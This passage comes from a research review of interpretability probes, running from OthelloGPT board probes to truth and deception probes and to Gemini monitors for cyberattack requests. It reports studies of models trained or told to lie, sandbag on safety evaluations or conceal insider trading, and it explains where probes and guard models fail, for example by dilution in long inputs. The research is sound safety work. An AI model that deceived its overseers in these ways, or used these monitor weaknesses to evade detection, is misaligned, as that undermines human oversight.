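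They also switched off the neurons that respond to one pattern of discs that makes a move legal. For squares outside the central 4 × 4 block, this cut the move's probability to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases. When a different pattern made the same move legal, switching off the same neurons had this effect in only 0.8% of cases. The rules therefore affect the output as described, but the network usually has other ways to reach the same prediction. Singh and colleagues also point to mechanisms for flipping discs that do not follow local rules.

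An accurate probe is compatible with either account, because it shows what the network represents but not how the network computes it. The difference matters on unusual boards, where several rules of thumb may fail together. Average accuracy over random games reveals little about such failures. Even at 99.6% accuracy, a probe gets about one square wrong for every four boards.

### Looking for the board without labels

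Sparse autoencoders search for features without labels, so in principle they could find the board features without a researcher first guessing that "mine" and "yours" are the right categories. The first tests of this in Othello gave poor results. In a *Research Report* on OthelloGPT, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) found that their autoencoders recovered only 9 of 180 board features, although linear probes can decode nearly all of them.

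The demand for sparsity may be one reason. Each of the 64 squares has three possible states, so there are 192 possible statements like "this square is empty", and exactly 64 of them are true on any board. An autoencoder that allows fewer than 64 active features cannot give each true statement its own feature, so it has to combine some statements or leave some out.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, turned the problem into a benchmark, using chess and Othello networks to compare autoencoders. One of its measures, coverage, takes the single best feature for each statement p about the board and averages the results:

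coverage = average over p of max_i F1(feature i, p)

F1 is high only if a feature is active on most of the boards where p is true and on few others. The benchmark also scores how well the features together reconstruct the board. When Cao and colleagues compared eight types of autoencoder with similar sparsity, this score ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. A poor result may therefore reflect the choice of autoencoder more than the network.

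*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) argues instead that autoencoders separate OthelloGPT's features more cleanly, while linear probes mainly find features that are useful for classification. For the board itself, the editing experiments are evidence against this claim about probes, because they show that the probes' directions also control the predicted moves. The low counts are a warning for language models, because an autoencoder's features may leave out a concept that the network represents and uses, and no one has a complete list of a language model's features to check against.

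### Do the squares share a structure?

A standard linear probe for the board uses 192 separate directions, with nothing to connect "E4 is mine" to "E5 is mine". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, fitted a probe that builds these directions from common parts. It learns a vector r_s for each square s and a vector f_c for each state c, then calculates

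score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c, where B = M(h)

Here h is the list of activations, and M is a learned linear map that turns h into a matrix B. For each square, the probe predicts the state c with the highest score. With 52 numbers per square vector and 2 per state vector, the probe reached about 99% accuracy using 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the separate probes. The learned square vectors also formed a curved surface on which the board's rows and columns were visible.

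This is still a linear probe, since every score is a weighted sum of the activations. When each square vector had 64 numbers, Lee and colleagues found that the directions the probe implies almost exactly matched those of ordinary linear probes. This match is weak evidence of structure, because at that size the new probe can reproduce any set of linear probes for the 64 squares. It needs about a third fewer parameters only because adding the same amount to all three scores for a square doesn't change the prediction, which makes one direction in three redundant. Better evidence comes from the finding that 52 dimensions are enough and from the geometry of the square vectors.

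Edits based on either kind of probe produced almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. Lee and colleagues tried ten strengths separately for each edited square in each test position, which makes success easier than using a fixed strength. The experiment therefore confirms that the new directions affect the output but gives no reason to prefer them to the old ones.

### Detecting illegal moves

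A decoded board describes a single position, but Othello's rules govern how one position changes into the next. Cao and colleagues tested whether OthelloGPT's activations indicate that a move has broken a rule. A move can be illegal because the square is occupied, because it traps no discs, or because it would be legal only for the other player.

The illegal examples were positions from legal games with a single move replaced by an illegal one. Each illegal example therefore shared all its earlier moves with a legal one, so the probe could not succeed by detecting the stage of the game. A linear probe at layer 5 separated legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe that also had to identify the broken rule was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four classes. It did worst on moves to occupied squares, which is surprising because probes can easily read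 whether a square is occupied.

They also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations z move at each step:

d_t = ‖z_t − z_(t−1)‖

They compared each d_t with the mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t at the same point in 2,000 legal games, and reversed the sign so that a shorter step than usual gives a higher value:

g_t = −(d_t − μ_t) / σ_t

The final score is √2 times the average of g over move t and the next three moves, minus √2 times its average over the four moves before t. If the averages are 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 0.71, which is above the 0.618 threshold that Cao and colleagues chose.

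This detector had an AUROC of about 0.68. It did best on moves that trap nothing (0.76) and worst on moves to occupied squares (0.60). Measuring the steps instead between the features of a sparse autoencoder raised the overall AUROC to about 0.75 for the best of the eight types.

These scores are above chance but far too low for an alarm. At the chosen threshold, the detector caught 66% of illegal moves and wrongly flagged 32% of legal ones. In a game with one illegal move among 50, it would raise about 16 false alarms. It also can't score a move until three more have been played. The researchers inserted the illegal moves themselves, so even the supervised probe's 0.94 may not hold for OthelloGPT's own errors.

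### From one game to general language models

OthelloGPT has only one set of rules to learn, and predicting legal moves requires little except the board state. Training on text puts far less pressure on a network to represent any one thing. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) takes a small step towards the variety of text. It trains 8-layer transformers of the same width on either a single game (20 million sequences) or a mixture of games (40 million), and provides board probes and editing experiments for them. With a mixed-game network, researchers can test whether one probe works across several sets of rules without matching activations between separately trained networks.

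In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven models with standard language-model designs, including GPT-2, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, to predict Othello moves. All seven learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy in a test that needed no labelled examples, and the features they learned were very similar. The basic finding therefore isn't limited to Li and colleagues' network. However, these models were trained on Othello, and learning how the squares fit together is a weaker result than learning which disc is on each square.

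In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three small instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families to play tic-tac-toe, rewarding good moves. They probed the models before and after training. The trained models chose the best move in 27–76% of positions, depending on the model and set-up, while the original models did so in at most 8% in the same answer format.

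Reinforcement learning hardly changed the probe results. Linear probes in the middle layer of the largest model (1.5 billion parameters) could already perfectly decode whose turn it was, how far the game had progressed and whether legal play could reach the position. Probes for concepts such as the strategic situation (whether a player must block, for instance) and the board's symmetry class had AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.86, and training changed none of these by more than 0.005. Nagar and Tan conclude that reinforcement learning taught the models to rely more on information in the prompt and did not add new abstractions.

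The perfect scores mean less here than they do in Othello, because the prompt describes the board. These models only have to retain that description, while OthelloGPT has to work out its board from the moves. Unreachable boards are also easy to detect. Of the 14,205 ways to fill the grid that no legal game can reach, 96% have an impossible number of Xs or Os, so counting the symbols is enough to identify nearly all of them.

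The models also did not always act on information they could decode. On unreachable boards, they still chose moves as usual. Nagar and Tan then copied activations at the answer token from one board's run into another's. At layer 25 of 28, this switched the model to the other board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board. At layers 13, 17 and 21, it had no effect. The middle-layer concepts at that token may therefore play no part in the decision. Alternatively, later layers could have retrieved the original position again from the tokens that describe the board, which still held it.

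General models also track games less reliably than the small specialists. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) gave chess puzzles to several language models. RedPajama, a general model with 3 billion parameters, produced a legal move in 19.3% of positions, and a version trained further on chess text did so in 83.7%. A 25-million-parameter model trained only on positions and their best moves produced one in 99.5%. Tang did not probe any of these models, and all are much smaller than today's leading models. Still, a model that rarely produces a legal move is unlikely to represent the board as clearly as OthelloGPT does.

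Probes can recover concepts stated in the prompt as well from general models as from the small ones, but there is less evidence for concepts that a model has to work out, and the scores are lower. A closer comparison would give an off-the-shelf language model only the list of moves, probe it for the board under both sets of labels, and edit what the probe finds. Neither study makes that comparison, because Nagar and Tan put the board in the prompt and Yuan and Søgaard trained their models on the game first.

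## Truth and deception probes in language models

The rules of chess determine whether a king is in check, regardless of the players' instructions. But a language model's statement has at least three properties that a researcher might label as its truth: whether it is true of the world, whether it matches what the model would normally answer, and whether it is what the prompt calls for. All three agree for an ordinary question that the model can answer. If a researcher prompts the model to play a flat-earther, however, "The Earth is flat" is the reply the prompt calls for, even though it is false and contradicts the model's normal answer. An honest mistake is also false, but it matches the model's normal answer.

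A lie detector has to target the second property, which researchers can define only through the model's behaviour. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) explains that Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and lying replies, counts a reply as a lie if a prompt told the model to deceive and the model gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise gets right. *Telling FIBS* (2026) includes a test that records the model's answers to multiple-choice questions, then pressures it to change them. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ask each question five times under a plain "helpful assistant" prompt and call a consistent answer the model's "default belief". They discard questions where this answer is wrong. That makes the labels cleaner, but default belief and truth then agree on every remaining question, so the test can't show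 which of the two a probe detects.

### Early truth probes

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a truth direction without using any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two statements, one that answers yes (x⁺) and one that answers no (x⁻). It then finds the probe p that minimises the average of

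(p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1)² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should when exactly one statement is true. The second term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to both. But whether a particular speaker would agree with the statements also reverses between the two, so it would satisfy the formula just as well as truth.

In a 2023 critique of truth probes, Levinstein and Herrmann found that another team's probes, trained on labelled statements, failed on statements containing the word "not", according to *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). Probes from contrast-consistent search had similar problems.

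Marks and Tegmark found that in Llama-2-70B, the truth of statements like "The city of Paris is in France" had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability the model gave them. For the negated versions, the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is still the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe trained only on affirmative statements could therefore learn to detect likely text, or closely associated names, and fail on negated ones. Marks and Tegmark recommended training on both. They also found directions that separated true from false statements across several topics, and edits along these directions made the models treat false statements as true. The directions for different topics were more closely aligned in larger models. For example, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, but in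 the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter version.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that a network could learn to represent truth because doing so helps it predict text. True statements tend to occur near other true ones, and false near false, so recognising whether a passage is mostly true or mostly false helps to predict the rest. They trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data with this pattern, and it learned to separate true from false linearly. If large models learn truth for the same reason, their truth directions may well depend on context.

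### Probes trained on instructions to deceive

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) used probes to detect deception rather than false statements. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) describes how they were trained. Each factual statement appears twice as the model's reply, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive, and the probe learns to distinguish the two cases. The training excludes the last five tokens of each reply, leaving fragments such as "The blue whale is the" that are not yet true or false. On held-out tests, which included models that concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999.

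The label in this training set is the instruction. No reply in it is a lie that the model chose to tell. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, works out how often the label "told to deceive" agrees with "lied" when a model writes its own replies:

agreement = ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Suppose a model lies in 5% of its replies when told to be honest and 90% when told to deceive. With equal numbers of replies under each instruction, the instruction correctly predicts whether a reply is a lie 92.5% of the time. A probe can therefore do well by detecting the instruction, and fail when a model lies without being told to.

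Natarajan and colleagues retrained this type of probe on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten deception datasets. Its average AUROC was 0.689, but individual results ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. The lowest came from questions in the MASK benchmark that pressure a model to contradict the answer it would otherwise give. Yet probes trained directly on each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations did contain the information a linear probe needed to detect deception.

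The researchers then trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The choice of honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the choice of layer only 2.7%. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the MASK result to 0.697. The best instructions for each dataset gave an average of 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because the researchers picked those instructions using the test results. The single probe that did best on separate validation data averaged 0.721.

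### When true and expected answers share a label

Jayabahu studied why a truth probe might score far below 0.5. Such a score could suggest that a deceptive model hides the truth or no longer represents it. In his experiment, the prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the bit and a rival its opposite. It answers with a letter, and the code matching letters to bits changes on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by detecting which letter comes next.

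A truth probe trained on the ally trials, where the model is supposed to be honest, could learn to track the answer the task calls for.

| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | Low |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | High |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | High |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | Low |

In the ally rows, the bit and the prescribed answer are the same label, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. Training on either gives the same probe, and no held-out test on allies can show which one it tracks. In the rival rows, the two labels are opposite, so any probe's AUROCs for them add up to 1. This probe's score is high when the bit is 0, so it tracks the prescribed answer perfectly and its AUROC for the truth is 0.

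A probe doesn't have to ignore the truth to invert completely. As a simplification, suppose the activations contain the truth t with strength s_t and the model's coming answer a with strength s_a, where t and a are each 1 or −1. A linear probe with the usual penalty on squared weights will weight each feature in proportion to its strength, so for some positive k

score = k(s_t² · t + s_a² · a)

On ally trials a = t, so the score always has the right sign. On rival trials a = −t, so the score becomes k(s_t² − s_a²) · t. If the answer is represented even slightly more strongly than the truth (s_a > s_t), every rival trial gets the wrong sign and the AUROC falls to 0. This would fit Jayabahu's results, in which ally-trained probes read the bit perfectly on rival trials at some earlier layers and inverted it only at later ones, where the network is presumably preparing its answer.

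He compared these probes with ones trained on ally and rival trials together. The table gives AUROCs for the secret bit on held-out rival trials at the final layer.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Trained on allies | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded for deceiving rivals (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, told to deceive rivals | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
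| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, but gives every rival the same answer | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, same | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two rows also fit the simplified formula. If a model gives every rival the same answer, a is constant on those trials and only t can affect the ranking.

The mixed-training results therefore show that the truth could still be read from the activations. The activations must also contain more than the prescribed answer and the user's role, because no weighted sum of those two can give the bit. Similarly, no weighted sum of "mine" and the player to move could give a disc's colour in OthelloGPT. But the mixed probes had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not compare the probes at equal training-set size. Mixed probes also need labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have.

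The probe may also be detecting a copy of the bit from the prompt. To test this, Jayabahu made Gemma infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. The mixed probe then stayed at chance through layer 16 before rising to 1.000, whereas it could decode the bit by layer 4 when the prompt stated it. This is evidence that Gemma computed the bit, but none of the models deceived reliably when they had to infer it.

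The study does not settle why truth and deception probes have failed elsewhere. Jayabahu cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) on four models that had gone through reinforcement learning. Deception probes on these models had a mean AUROC of 0.376 outside the probes' training domain, although the reinforcement learning never targeted the probes. Jayabahu did not test mixed training on those models. Reversing the sign of every probe would raise the mean only to 0.624, and the standard deviation of 0.261 suggests that the results varied widely, so complete inversion can't explain all of them.

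Retraining a probe for each condition can also make a model's representations seem to change more than they do. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 versions of its instructions and trained a new ally-only probe for each. These probes' AUROCs on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, but a single frozen probe, trained under a fifteenth version, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same trials. Most of the variation therefore came from refitting. In the most extreme case, both probes were perfect on held-out allies, but the retrained probe scored 0.080 on rivals and the frozen one scored 0.986. Frozen probes can also mislead. One that was trained on stated bits fell to 0.282 on inferred bits, although a retrained probe could read those perfectly.

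### Truth directions that flip during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether a truth probe keeps working as a conversation goes on. They mainly used Gemma 3 27B. Their probe reads the activations at a "yes" or "no" answer and predicts whether that answer is factually correct. They gave the model both answers to every question and measured

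margin = Σ [φ(q, correct answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)]

where φ is the probe's score before it becomes a probability, and the sum runs over the questions q. A negative margin means that, overall, wrong answers look more factual to the probe than correct ones.

Lampinen and colleagues began with a prompt announcing that it was "opposite day", followed by two questions with reversed answers. The outputs of a probe trained without this prompt flipped. The same happened with a probe for ethics, and with both kinds of probe in another model, Qwen3 14B. The researchers recognised that the probe might have learned which answer was expected, so they added opposite-day examples to its training set, much as Jayabahu mixed allies and rivals.

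The improved probe still flipped in longer conversations. One conversation was a published exchange about whether the model is conscious. In another, the model talks about the power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Lampinen and colleagues replayed these scripts as though Gemma had taken part, then asked it general questions and questions about the conversation's topic.

| Questions | When asked | Gemma's accuracy | Sign of the probe's margin |
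|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | No conversation | 99.0% | Positive |
| General facts | After either conversation | 95.0% | Positive |
| Consciousness | No conversation | 86.4% | Positive |
| Consciousness | After that conversation | 36.4% | Negative |
| Chakras | No conversation | 77.8% | Positive |
| Chakras | After that conversation | 0% | Negative |

The probe therefore kept working for facts unrelated to the conversation but inverted on the conversation's topic. A live conversation with Gemma about consciousness had a similar effect to the replayed one. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Science-fiction stories that the model appeared to have written on request changed the margin much less. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed somewhat weaker flips, and the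 4-billion-parameter version hardly changed. Contrast-consistent search was even less robust, because after a long conversation its probes often fell below chance even on general facts.

The labels for the consciousness questions are debatable because the researchers had to decide that "no" is the factual answer when a model is asked whether it has experiences. The chakra questions are less ambiguous, and the probe flipped on those too.

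Steering became unreliable too. For this test, Lampinen and colleagues used the token just before the answer and a direction that predicts "yes". Pushing the activations along this direction made Gemma answer "yes" more often when there was no prior conversation and after the consciousness conversation, but "no" more often after the chakra conversation. A successful test in one long conversation therefore doesn't guarantee the same effect in another.

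### Did the representation change, or did the probe track something else?

If a truth probe's output flips during a conversation, the model may now represent different statements as true. Alternatively, the probe may have been tracking something that usually correlates with truth, such as the answer that fits the speaker, and the conversation broke that correlation. An OthelloGPT colour probe fitted only to Black's turns would be a simple example of the second case. It could identify colours correctly by detecting which pieces belong to the player to move, then label them the wrong way round on White's turns even though the network had not changed.

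Lampinen and colleagues interpret their results as role-play, in which the representations adapt to the part the model is playing without a deeper change in its knowledge. Training the probe on opposite-day prompts can't rule out that it tracks the role. The opposite-day prompt includes a statement that answers will be reversed, which the chakra conversation lacks.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found that role-play can leave a probe's truth scores mostly unchanged. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, and scored false statements that the person would have believed, such as that light travels through an aether. On their scale, 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones. Fine-tuning the model on answers in character raised the scores of these statements by only 0.05,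 and a more intensive form of character training raised them by 0.124. Prompts and examples also changed what the model said far more than they changed the probe's scores.

Scores moved further in models with emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on narrow harmful data causes broader bad behaviour. Scores for false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and when challenged, the model defended false claims 56% of the time. Fine-tuning had also changed the truth direction, which had a cosine similarity of about 0.58 to the original, so Sturgeon and colleagues trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model. The shift in scores remained when they used the original probe. Some training may therefore change what a model represents as true, while playing a character usually does not.

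Von Klinski and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that probes track something other than truth. They had three models answer questions as 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. In the ordinary test, true replies come from the helpful assistant and false ones from the character, so a probe can succeed by recognising the prompt. A stricter version places both replies after the character's prompt. They also built a test of obedience, in which the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets and only the wrong answer has them.

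One of the probes reads the model's activations at its answer to a follow-up question about whether it lied. It comes from *Did you lie?* (2026), where median accuracy was 0.79 to 0.82 across three wordings of the question. The table shows AUROCs for six of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Own prompts | Same prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
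| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Statements plus forced wrong answers (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

In the obedience test, the first five probes usually ranked the wrong but obedient answer as more truthful. The new probe scored perfectly, which is unsurprising because its training data included questions where the prompt demands the wrong answer and the correct reply disobeys it. But its training data did not include the characters, and it still scored 0.976 at separating their true and false replies. The truth was therefore still readable for these prompts, and the older probes had failed to detect it.

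That does not fully explain the flips in Gemma, because von Klinski and colleagues used single questions rather than long conversations. A closer test would fit probes on both general facts and flipped facts after several conversations, then try them on a new conversation. If one direction worked throughout, the problem was in the original probe. If no single direction did, the model might use a different code for each conversation, as Gupta and colleagues proposed for TabPFN's tables.

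### Training on more kinds of truth

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how well probes trained on one kind of truth work on others, again with Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any one of five domains (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. But they had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user, and on a test where the prompt asks for false statements. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on every one, so a general direction existed that training on a single domain didn't find.

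They also report that a similarity measure predicts transfer almost perfectly:

similarity(A, B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A × w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of probes trained on datasets A and B, and Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test set, B. This measure explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The close fit is not very surprising, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test set. Probe B ranks that set almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores closely match B's must also do well. The measure requires a probe trained on the test domain, so it can't predict transfer to kinds of lies that nobody has examples of.

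Broad training data can also help probes detect deception in agents. The probes in *Telling FIBS*, trained on up to 152,980 examples, detected sabotage better than a separate language model acting as a monitor. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe on a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters beat the monitor by 25 to 28 percentage points in the share of steps flagged after sabotage had begun.

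### Fewer directions for the probe to use

Another repair keeps the training examples but restricts which activation directions the probe can use. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on role-playing scenarios in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on other forms of deception. They first computed the 100 directions along which the training activations vary most, known as principal components. They then had a language model compare the examples at both ends of each component and rate whether the contrast would carry over to new settings. The final probe used the 19 highest-rated components.

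This raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on reports that concealed insider trading, and from 0.606 to 0.662 on deliberate underperformance. When the researchers used labelled test examples to choose the components, but still trained the probe's weights on role-playing, the AUROC reached 0.929 and 0.832, respectively. The rating method recovered 78% of that improvement on insider trading and 25% on underperformance. A probe using the 19 components that varied most did much worse, so the gain did not come simply from having fewer inputs. A third test set left little room for improvement. All these results come from one layer of one model and one training set.

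In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) obtained their directions from characters instead. They asked Llama 3.2-3B to answer ten questions as 8 deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and 7 honest ones, such as a fact checker. They averaged the activations for each character, found the main directions of variation among the averages, and trained probes on only the first three of these directions. They built a similar set of directions for sycophancy.

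Across five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets, these probes did better than ordinary ones on most pairs of different training and test datasets. The largest gains came where ordinary probes had transferred poorly. They did worse in some cases, especially when the training and test data came from the same dataset. With only 84 to 599 training examples, the ordinary probes could have fitted any labels, like the image probes trained on 100 pictures. Individual comparisons are also noisy. One of the sycophancy test sets has 30 balanced examples, and at that size the AUROC of a chance-level probe has a standard error of about 0.11.

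### Good readings with little effect

A repaired probe may detect truth better without showing what drives the model's answers. Jayabahu pushed Gemma's activations at layer 32 along both of his probe directions, in a version of the model told to deceive rivals. When the bit was 1, the rate of truthful answers ranged only from 0.365 to 0.524 along the mixed probe's direction, compared with 0.161 to 0.929 along the ally-only direction.

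Similarly, Ying and colleagues found that pushing along a direction specific to one kind of truth made Llama more confident in correct answers, while pushing along the general direction made it slightly worse. A general truth direction may therefore be useful for detection even if it has little effect on what the model writes.

### Tracing what feeds a truth probe

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced a probe's score back through the network. The score is θ · x, where θ is the probe's direction and x the activations. They used transcoders, which approximate part of each layer's computation with a small number of active features. Researchers usually trace the effect of such features on the next word rather than on a probe's score.

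Their truth probe for Gemma-2-2B relied partly on features that do not represent truth. One responded to the names of cities and countries, and helped to detect false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Another responded to factual claims in the style of a news agency, and a third to names in academic settings. These features suit the training data, which included statements about places, but may be of little use for detecting false claims on other subjects. A person can spot confounders in image probes, such as the roads behind cars, by inspecting the pictures. Circuit tracing is a way to look for similar confounders in text.

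Palit and colleagues then switched off different groups of features and measured the effect on the probe's score and on the next word.

| Features switched off in Gemma-2-2B | Toxicity score (originally 102.5) | Next word changed | Truth score (originally 41.9) | Next word changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those that feed only the probe | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Those that feed only the next word | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
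| Those that feed both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that models use separate circuits to represent a concept and to produce the output. The toxicity results support this, but the truth results support it only weakly. Features that feed only the truth probe account for 29% of its score, and switching them off still changes the next word in a quarter of cases. Most of the score depends on features that also help choose the next word. The separation did not replicate in Llama-3.2-1B, where switching off the features specific to the truth probe had almost no effect on its score.

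## Probes that monitor Gemini on long inputs

Most of the truth probes in the previous section read short statements or replies, but a probe that monitors a deployed model has to handle whatever users send. A chess position always has 64 squares, while an input to Gemini, Google's language model, can run to about a million tokens, and the relevant passage may be anywhere in it. The probe therefore needs a pooling rule, which combines the activations of all the tokens into one score.

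A probe can read only the last token. In a model that reads from left to right, that token's activations can draw on everything before it, but they may not preserve a detail from far back. Averaging over all tokens includes every passage, though each may contribute only a little. Taking the maximum over tokens preserves the strongest signal, but one misleading token can then cause a false alarm. A probe can also learn which tokens to read. Finding the relevant signal is less difficult for image probes because, although an object can be anywhere in the picture, the picture has a fixed size.

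### One strong token among 10,000

Suppose a probe gives every ordinary token a score of −1 and one token in a harmful request a score of 20, and raises an alarm when the average score is above 0. In a prompt of 10 tokens, the average is (20 − 9) / 10 = 1.1, so the probe catches the request. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the average is (20 − 9,999) / 10,000, or about −1, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

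An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others:

score = Σ a_j v_j, where a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_k)

Here v_j is token j's evidence of harm and s_j is its attention score, with a higher score giving the token more weight. Both are weighted sums of the token's activations, which a small neural network sometimes processes first. Suppose s is 5 for the strong token and 0 for the others. The strong token then gets 94% of the weight in the short prompt but only 1.5% in the long one, because the small weights of the other 9,999 tokens add up.

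| Pooling rule | 10 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.1 | −1.0 |
| Attention | 18.8 | −0.7 |
| Maximum | 20 | 20 |
| Attention within 10 neighbouring tokens, then the maximum | 18.8 | 18.8 |

The attention probe would catch the long prompt if s were above about 6.2. But training on short prompts does little to push s that high, since a value of 5 already works well on them.

Taking the maximum has the opposite weakness, because a longer input has more chances to cause a false alarm. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a harmless prompt of 100 tokens would cause a false alarm 0.01% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens would do so 59% of the time. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real rate would rise more slowly with length.

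### Short training prompts, long test prompts

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested these rules on a practical task at Google DeepMind. Their probes read one layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Harmless requests, such as a programmer's request for a security review, can look very similar. The researchers trained the probes almost entirely on short prompts. For the long tests, they combined short requests with whole code repositories, placing harmful requests at the start, at the end or before the last repository. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

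They compared existing probes with two designs of their own. MultiMax uses several sets of weights, called heads, takes each head's highest-scoring token and adds up the results:

score = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j)

where y_j are the processed activations of token j and v_h are the weights of head h. The other design, a rolling-mean attention probe, computes an attention-weighted average in every run of 10 neighbouring tokens and takes the highest. It can respond to a short passage without letting a single token decide the result.

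| Detector | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Missed long attacks | Missed short attacks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 13.7% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 11.4% | 8.6% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.9% | 10.0% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax | 7.8% | 0.4% | 15.3% | 5.4% |
| Rolling-mean attention | 1.2% | 3.0% | 8.6% | 2.6% |
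| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 9.4% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.6% | 2.0% |

Much as the worked example suggests, the average and plain attention probes handled short attacks reasonably well but missed nearly all the long ones. MultiMax caught almost every long attack but raised more false alarms, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. The rolling-mean design avoided both missing nearly all the long attacks and flagging most of the harmless long prompts.

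Small differences in the table mean little, because nearly all the percentages for long attacks are consistent with a test set of 231 prompts, of which the rolling-mean probe missed about 7 and Flash about 14. The weighted error combines nine error rates. The paper's stated weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions, but the published totals match a weight of 2 for missed attacks. With a weight of 5, Flash's error would be 3.1% and the rolling-mean probe's 4.2%, a wider gap than the table shows.

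Dilution also affects detectors that read text. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guard models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe content, on short unsafe passages hidden in harmless text. On average, the models caught 76% of the unsafe passages when the text was about 250 words long and 25% when it was about 32,000. When copies of the unsafe passage filled the whole text, the share caught fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss came from dilution rather than length.

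### What more varied training data adds

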